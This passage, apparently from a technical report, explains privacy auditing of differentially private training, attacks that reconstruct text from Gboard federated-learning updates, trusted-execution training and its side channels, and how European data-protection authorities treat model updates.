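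An observer needs the whole record to compute its gradient or loss, so they can't use these tests to find data they don't already have. Outside an audit, an attacker may know roughly when the record entered the training data, based on a subscription date or federated round.

### When the auditor sees every step

The attack that gave a floor of 0.31 used an ordinary photo and only the final model's answers. Nasr and colleagues also tested stronger attackers against the same algorithm. The strongest saw every snapshot and inserted a gradient it had designed. The researchers also gave the other training examples the labels that the model already predicted and set the learning rate to zero, so the rest of the data hardly disturbed the measurement. Against this attacker, the floor was 3.6 for a guarantee of 4. The first floor was therefore low mainly because the attacker was weak, and a developer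 who had relied on it would have underestimated what the algorithm can leak.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) obtains lower bounds on privacy loss close to the guarantee on ordinary data sets, provided that the auditor sees every update. The best canary is a gradient that is zero everywhere except in one parameter, where it equals the clipping bound. At each step, the auditor makes the measurement described in the previous section along the canary's direction, once with the canary and once without, and the results follow the same two bell curves.

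Knowing the shape of the curves makes the audit much cheaper. The auditor can convert the error rates directly into the distance between the centres,

$$d=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share of a standard bell curve into the point below which that share lies. Suppose an attacker has 5 per cent false alarms and 36 per cent misses. The general inequality gives a floor of only 2.5. The bell-curve formula gives a distance of 2, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 when $\delta$ is 1 in 100,000.

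In one comparison, the bell-curve method needed 1,000 observations to reach the theoretical value, while the general method needed 100 million. Since every training step supplies observations, two training runs are enough. The audit also found bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed. However, it requires an extra assumption about the shape of the program's noise, because the auditor measures single steps and calculates the privacy loss of the whole run from them. If the noise has a different shape, the calculated figure can be wrong.

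### When the auditor sees only the last model

Whether hiding the earlier snapshots helps depends largely on how often the canary takes part. Suppose its clipped gradient always falls on one parameter that no other example moves, as in the best canary above. If the canary takes part in every step, each step adds the same amount to that parameter, plus noise. The parameter's final value then contains the sum of all the measurements, which is what an observer of the full series would calculate. An observer who sees only the final model therefore has the same detection rate as one who sees every snapshot, such as the 64 per cent calculated earlier for 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 5.

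If the canary takes part only once, however, an observer who has the snapshots from just before and after that step detects it 99 per cent of the time at a noise multiplier of 0.25. An observer who has only the model after 100 steps detects it about 11 per cent of the time, because the signal is the same but the noise is ten times as large.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, by Cebere and colleagues, tested crafted gradients of this kind when the attacker sees only the last model. Hiding the earlier snapshots gave no extra protection when the attacker inserted a crafted gradient at every step. When the attacker inserted one less often, the measured lower bound on the leak reached the theoretical limit only with an artificial loss and large batches. Annamalai's artificial loss, described in the previous section, also raised the last model's leak to the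 limit.

Real examples affect more than one parameter, and later steps respond to the changes they cause. An auditor can still measure high lower bounds on privacy loss without seeing any intermediate snapshot. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) started training from the worst parameters they could find, since the privacy proof holds for any starting parameters. With a privacy guarantee of ε = 10, they measured lower bounds of 7.21 on handwritten digits and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 when training on 1,000 records, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full data sets. For the 1,000 digits, the true loss through the last model therefore lies between 7.21 and 10, so hiding the intermediate snapshots can't have reduced the loss much in that set-up. Hiding them may help more when training starts from ordinary parameters.

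The 2021 audits found a smaller difference between the two kinds of observer. When the canary was one fixed, specially crafted record, seeing every snapshot raised the floor only slightly above what the last model gave. The snapshots were more useful when the attacker could redesign the canary at each step, which raised the floor from 0.25 to 0.37 for a classifier of shopping records with a guarantee of 2. In both cases, the attacker used the highest or the average loss over all the snapshots. Neither measures the change from one snapshot to the next, so these experiments probably understate what an attacker could learn from the series.

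### Auditing a single training run

For the largest models, even two training runs are impractical. An auditor can instead use a single run, include each of hundreds of canaries with probability one half, and have the attacker guess which were included. Ignoring $\delta$, the attacker's expected accuracy is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 73 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is 1. Accuracy clearly above the bound for a given $\varepsilon$ shows that the true $\varepsilon$ is higher.

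A canary's score is hard to judge from a single run, because some pictures are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. The strongest attacks train many extra models without the canary for comparison. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, replaced the extra models with an early snapshot of the same run, which has learned the task but not yet memorised individual pictures. An image generator makes variations of the canary, and the early snapshot scores them. The attacker then checks whether the final model is surprisingly confident about the canary compared with those scores.

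They planted 500 mislabelled pictures in models trained with differential privacy. On CIFAR-10, their attack measured an $\varepsilon$ of 1.78, compared with 1.29 for an earlier single-run method and 2.99 for an attack that trains extra models. The figures are slightly high because the researchers chose the snapshot, generator settings and number of guesses that gave the highest result. An auditor who wants a strict lower bound has to make such choices on separate data, as Michel and colleagues did with their thresholds.

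The canaries also differ from most real records. The model has to memorise a mislabelled picture to fit its label, and a gradient confined to a single parameter may not match any photo. An audit with such canaries therefore tends to overstate the risk to a typical person. It is more relevant to people with unusual records, such as a patient with a rare combination of test results, because their gradients may also stand out from the rest of the batch.

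## Evidence from systems in use

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented system in which people's messages train a shared model. Its models suggest the next word and rank possible corrections. They are small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters in 2023, but they learn from what people type into every app on their phones.

### The keyboard up to 2023

Gboard was one of Google's first products to use federated learning, so only model updates left the phone (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023).

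Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tested how much the updates reveal about users' training data. They extracted the next-word model from Google's keyboard app and trained it on batches of 16 to 256 four-word sentences from a collection of American text messages. They assumed an observer who has the model from before and after one user's training, as Google's server would.

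Every word the user types is at some point the correct next word, so training raises that word's output bias and lowers the biases of words the user didn't type. This is the same rule used to infer a label from the sign of a change, applied to a whole vocabulary. After training on "learning online is not so private", the only biases that stood out were those of the six words in the sentence. Word recovery stayed accurate with larger batches and more local training. The main limit was the model's vocabulary of 9,502 words, which lacked many names and slang terms.

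Suliman and Leith put the recovered words in order by having the updated model generate sentences using only those words. The model had just trained on the user's messages, so it tended to continue them correctly. They kept the sentences that were much more likely under the updated model than under the old one. Longer local training protects images, but it improved these text reconstructions because the model fitted the user's text more closely.

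Secure aggregation would have hidden the individual updates, but Google had not yet deployed it in the keyboard. Suliman and Leith also doubted that uploads were anonymous, because most of the usage data that Google's software sends carries an identifier that Google can link to the user's account.

A year later, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google had trained more than twenty keyboard models with differential privacy and would require it for every future launch. Google used DP-FTRL, the method with partly cancelling noise, which doesn't need a random sample of phones. The models' zCDP ranged from 0.2 to 2. An observer who accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could therefore detect a phone's participation at most about 16 per cent of the time for the best-protected model and 64 per cent for the worst.

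Only two of the models also used secure aggregation. For the others, Google's server could still read each phone's update before adding the noise.

The protection also depended on how many people typed in a language. Each round used at least 6,500 phones. With a million phones in total, some must be reused after at most 153 rounds, so one phone could take part about 20 times in 3,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues concluded that strong guarantees are hard to reach for groups of this size. Starting from a model trained on public web pages helped by saving about 1,000 rounds of training on private text.

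### Sending the text itself, encrypted

In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones no longer compute gradients. They upload encrypted training data to Google's servers, which do the training inside trusted execution environments. These are machines, or parts of machines, whose processor encrypts the memory so that the operator can't read it. The processor also measures the running software and signs the result, so another computer can check that it is dealing with a particular program. Google uses processors from AMD and Intel.

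Google first publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full text of the training program and the fingerprints of the software that will run it. Each phone then fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted execution environments. The phone checks that the log lists both the key service's software and the policy, encrypts its data, ties the data to the policy and uploads it. The key service releases the decryption key only to an environment whose signed measurements match the policy.

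The training program runs entirely inside these environments, where it computes the updates, clips them and adds the noise. The operator can read only the series of noised snapshots that the program releases. The hardware doesn't check whether the noise is sufficient. That depends on the program, which outsiders can read in the log.

If the operator could restart training after a crash and make the program release the same round again with fresh noise, the operator could average the copies to reduce the noise. With 25 copies, a noise multiplier of 5 would in effect fall to 1, and the highest possible detection rate for one release would rise from 7 to 26 per cent. The key service therefore records the latest release. If a program that publishes a snapshot every ten rounds fails in round 206, it may resume from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205 but not from an earlier one.

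#### A different promise

When Google announced federated learning in 2017, it told phone owners that all the training data stayed on their device. In the new system, training data leaves the device, but Google still calls it federated learning. Its researchers had proposed a definition in 2024 based on people's control over their data, over which programs may use it and over how far the results are anonymised. That definition doesn't require the computing to happen on the phone.

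The change probably reduces leakage through updates. Previously, the text stayed on the phone, but the phone sent an update from which an observer could recover much of the text. Now, nobody outside the protected hardware sees an individual phone's update.

However, a failure of the new hardware protection would be worse than a failure of secure aggregation, because it would give an attacker the text itself, from millions of phones whose uploads are stored together. An attacker who broke secure aggregation would still have to reconstruct the text from updates. Google limits the risk by making the keys expire, for example after 30 days, though Daly and colleagues describe the enforcement as best-effort.

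Outside checks have become easier. Phone owners used to be able to inspect the software on their own device, with substantial effort, but not the server's. Now anyone can read the server's training program, even without owning a participating phone. Phone owners can still opt out, but most will never read the log, and the software that checks it for them also comes from Google.

#### What changed in practice

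The clearest comparison comes from training a Japanese language model. Under the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training, and 8.5 million of them contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million received no work, and 6.5 million received some but didn't finish it. Under the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

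Both runs were set to 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones, or 19.5 million contributions. On average, each contributing phone therefore took part 2.3 times under the old system, while each upload was used 1.1 times under the new one. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of participations fell from 8 to 3, and the minimum gap between them rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. The new system needs less noise because participations are fewer and further apart.

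Google also tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in service, after an adjustment that put both on the same noise method. This lowers the highest possible detection rate at 5 per cent false alarms from about 30 to about 16 per cent. Typing speed and the share of suggestions that people corrected were about the same for both models. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

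These results show that a stronger guarantee need not make the keyboard worse. The models had at most 10 million parameters, a sixteenth as many as the smallest model that Shrikanth and colleagues attacked. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs inside the protected environments and faster communication between machines.

### What the hardware doesn't hide

The operator can still see which encrypted uploads enter each round. The guarantee holds despite this, but Google loses the extra protection of secret sampling.

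Side channels are a more serious weakness. These are traces of a computation that remain visible when its contents are encrypted, such as the length of a message or the amount of memory a program uses. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and their Google colleagues (2026) list six side channels in the company's own platform and show how an insider could use two of them to bypass differential privacy.

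Suppose the platform counts how many people use each app on each type of phone. Several protected machines each count part of the data and send their encrypted partial counts to another machine, which adds the noise. To learn whether one person uses Reddit on an Android phone or an iPhone, the insider arranges for that person's data to be counted along with fake users who have only Android phones. The encrypted message is 190 bytes long if the person also has an Android phone and 217 bytes if they have an iPhone, which needs an extra entry. The insider can tell which phone the person has from the message's length alone. The noise does not prevent this because it is added after the message is sent.

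Memory use can reveal the same fact. A program that stores counts in a table reserves more memory when the table fills up. The insider submits just enough fake categories that one more would make the table grow, then watches whether the person's data makes it grow.

Google has added random padding to the messages to hide their length. For the memory attack, Bell-Clark and colleagues propose making the table grow at a slightly random moment. They leave the other four side channels as open research problems: the timing of messages, the memory locations a program reads or writes, the code it runs, and changes in the contents of its memory. Watching the last three currently requires administrator control of the machine. AMD's processors always encrypt the same content in the same location the same way, so an administrator can compare the encrypted memory at two moments and see which parts have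 changed. Similarly, an observer of a language model's snapshots can see which rows of the word table have changed.

Bell-Clark and colleagues studied counts and sums, not model training, so their attacks don't directly show that an insider could read messages from the keyboard system. Training might leak in a similar way, though, because a language model looks up each word it reads in a table with one row per word. In the 2023 keyboard models, a row held 96 numbers, or 384 bytes at the usual precision. Processors typically manage memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes, so an administrator who saw which block the program read could narrow a word down to about ten candidates. Nobody has shown this against Google's system, and the program could hide its lookups by reading the whole table each time, though this would be slower.

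A proof supports the guarantee for the released snapshots, but the claim that the operator sees nothing else depends on trusted execution environments, hardware in which researchers keep finding leaks. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known limitations.

### Hospitals, banks and farms

When organisations train a model together, the people whose data is at risk are often not the participants. Hospitals train on patients' scans and banks on customers' payments, and the patients and customers never receive the model. *TechDispatch #1/2025*, a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data-protection authority, describes hospitals that worked together on brain tumours because no single site had enough cases.

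These groups are more exposed to one another than keyboard users are. Google's old system sent each phone only a few snapshots, hundreds of rounds apart, and in its new system phones only upload data and receive no snapshots to train on. A hospital that joins every round gets every snapshot and can work out the combined update of a few known partners.

In *Private Computation Space*, Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026) describe in detail a system for farms. In an American survey they cite, 69 per cent of farmers had privacy concerns when asked to share data. For instance, competitors could profit from knowing that a farm has a crop disease. In this system, farm data stays on small local computers. Each site sends its update to a trusted execution environment in a public cloud, which combines the updates and adds noise.

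One model finds plants in photographs so that another program can judge from leaf colour whether the soil lacks nitrogen. The model ran for six months at research sites in New York. The other model predicts how much water the land will lose the next day, and ran for ten months with data from ten Californian weather stations. The table shows how much differential privacy lowered each model's score, out of a maximum of 1.

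| Task | Without noise | With noise | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding plants in photos (overlap with the correct outline) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 10 |
| Predicting water loss (share of variation explained) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 10.49 |

The noisy models were still better than the worst model trained at a single site, by 22.4 and 9.1 per cent. But an $\varepsilon$ of 10 gives only a weak guarantee about membership, since it can allow a detection rate of 64 per cent. Lei and colleagues also describe the guarantee as covering individual records, such as one photo, while a farmer is likely to worry about facts that many photos share, such as a diseased crop.

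Secure aggregation didn't suit the farms because it needs several rounds of coordination and rural connections often fail. The protected hardware added less than 2 per cent to the training time. Lei and colleagues exclude side channels and hardware attacks from their threat model. Their two deployments put little private information at risk, because the photos came from research sites and the weather records were already public. The deployments show that such a system can run for months on cheap equipment, but not yet how well it protects data that somebody wants to steal.

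### Public training runs

Some groups train language models over the internet on computers that belong to many owners. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way in 2024. The owners contributed computing power, and the training text came from public collections.

Unlike in a hospital network, observers may get many snapshots, but the participants have no private data in them. The people at risk are those whose names, addresses or posts are in the web text, and searching that text would be easier than reconstructing it from an update. The risk would change if owners trained on their own documents, because a run that posted a snapshot after every step would then show the public everything a server sees in ordinary federated learning except each participant's separate update.

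### A theft would leave no trace

In the experiments described so far, researchers reconstructed images and text from updates using data they already had. Suliman and Leith came closest to attacking a real service, since they used the keyboard's actual model, but they produced the updates themselves and took no data from users.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. Unlike a database thief, who has to break in and may leave a record, an observer of snapshots already has legitimate access to them, as the server, a partner or a member of the public. The observer can subtract one snapshot from another on their own computer, where neither the developer nor the people in the data can detect it. A victim whose message leaked would also struggle to show that it came from a model update and not from a hacked phone or a careless friend.

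Server operators often have easier ways to learn about their users, and criminals usually have easier ways to steal data. This may explain a lack of attacks on phones better than the mathematical difficulty of such attacks. The lack of attacks is less reassuring for hospitals or banks, where the updates may be the only way to get a partner's records.

### How data-protection authorities treat updates and models

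The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to model snapshots only if they count as personal data. If a company's updates qualified as anonymous, the GDPR wouldn't restrict sharing them.

In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed when AI models can be considered anonymous. It told authorities to judge each model individually. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data by querying it. The Board considers that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", as quoted in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

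Authorities have been more specific about federated learning. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post published by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, Britain's data-protection regulator advised organisations to assess the risk from attackers who observe gradients, single clients' updates or changes in the model over time. If they find one, the regulator wants them to add other protections, such as differential privacy.

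The EDPS briefing of June 2025, which isn't an official policy position, warns against assuming that exchanged updates or finished models are anonymous. It also describes reconstruction as complicated and possible for only a fraction of the training data. That description fits many image experiments but is too reassuring for text, where attackers have recovered every sentence from small batches.

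France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), announced in July 2025 that the GDPR may apply to models trained on personal data. A developer who concludes that it doesn't apply must be able to document why. According to CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, this documentation should in most cases include the results of re-identification attacks. Like the audits described in the previous section, these tests can make a leaky model look safe if the attack is weak.

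The most detailed guidance is a draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). One of its examples uses the same subtraction as an attack on two sums. A company publishes that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report gives €480,000 for the five who work in one team. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The Board warns that combining several aggregates from the same original data is a common way to expose individuals. Two snapshots of one training run are aggregates of this kind. The Board counts attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models among the advanced versions of this technique.

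To test whether a conclusion about a person comes from their data, the Board suggests producing the output again without that person's records and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the conclusion doesn't make the model that person's data. This test is close to the comparison behind differential privacy, but it covers one person and one conclusion at a time.

The draft also gives legal weight to whether an attacker can confirm the results. In another example, an attacker infers the salaries of a company's staff and gets one right with reasonable precision, but can't tell which. The Board doesn't count this as a breach of anonymity. This defence fails against an attack that certifies each record it recovers, like the one by Diana and colleagues, and the Board considers one identifiable person enough for a technique to succeed.

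The Board treats encryption as a limit on access, not as anonymisation, because someone with the key can reverse it. The messages that keyboard users upload therefore aren't anonymous just because the operator can't read them. The Board also expects re-identification to get easier over time and wants data that becomes identifiable to count as personal again. If that happens to an old snapshot, the developer can delete its own copy but can't retrieve the copies that others have downloaded.
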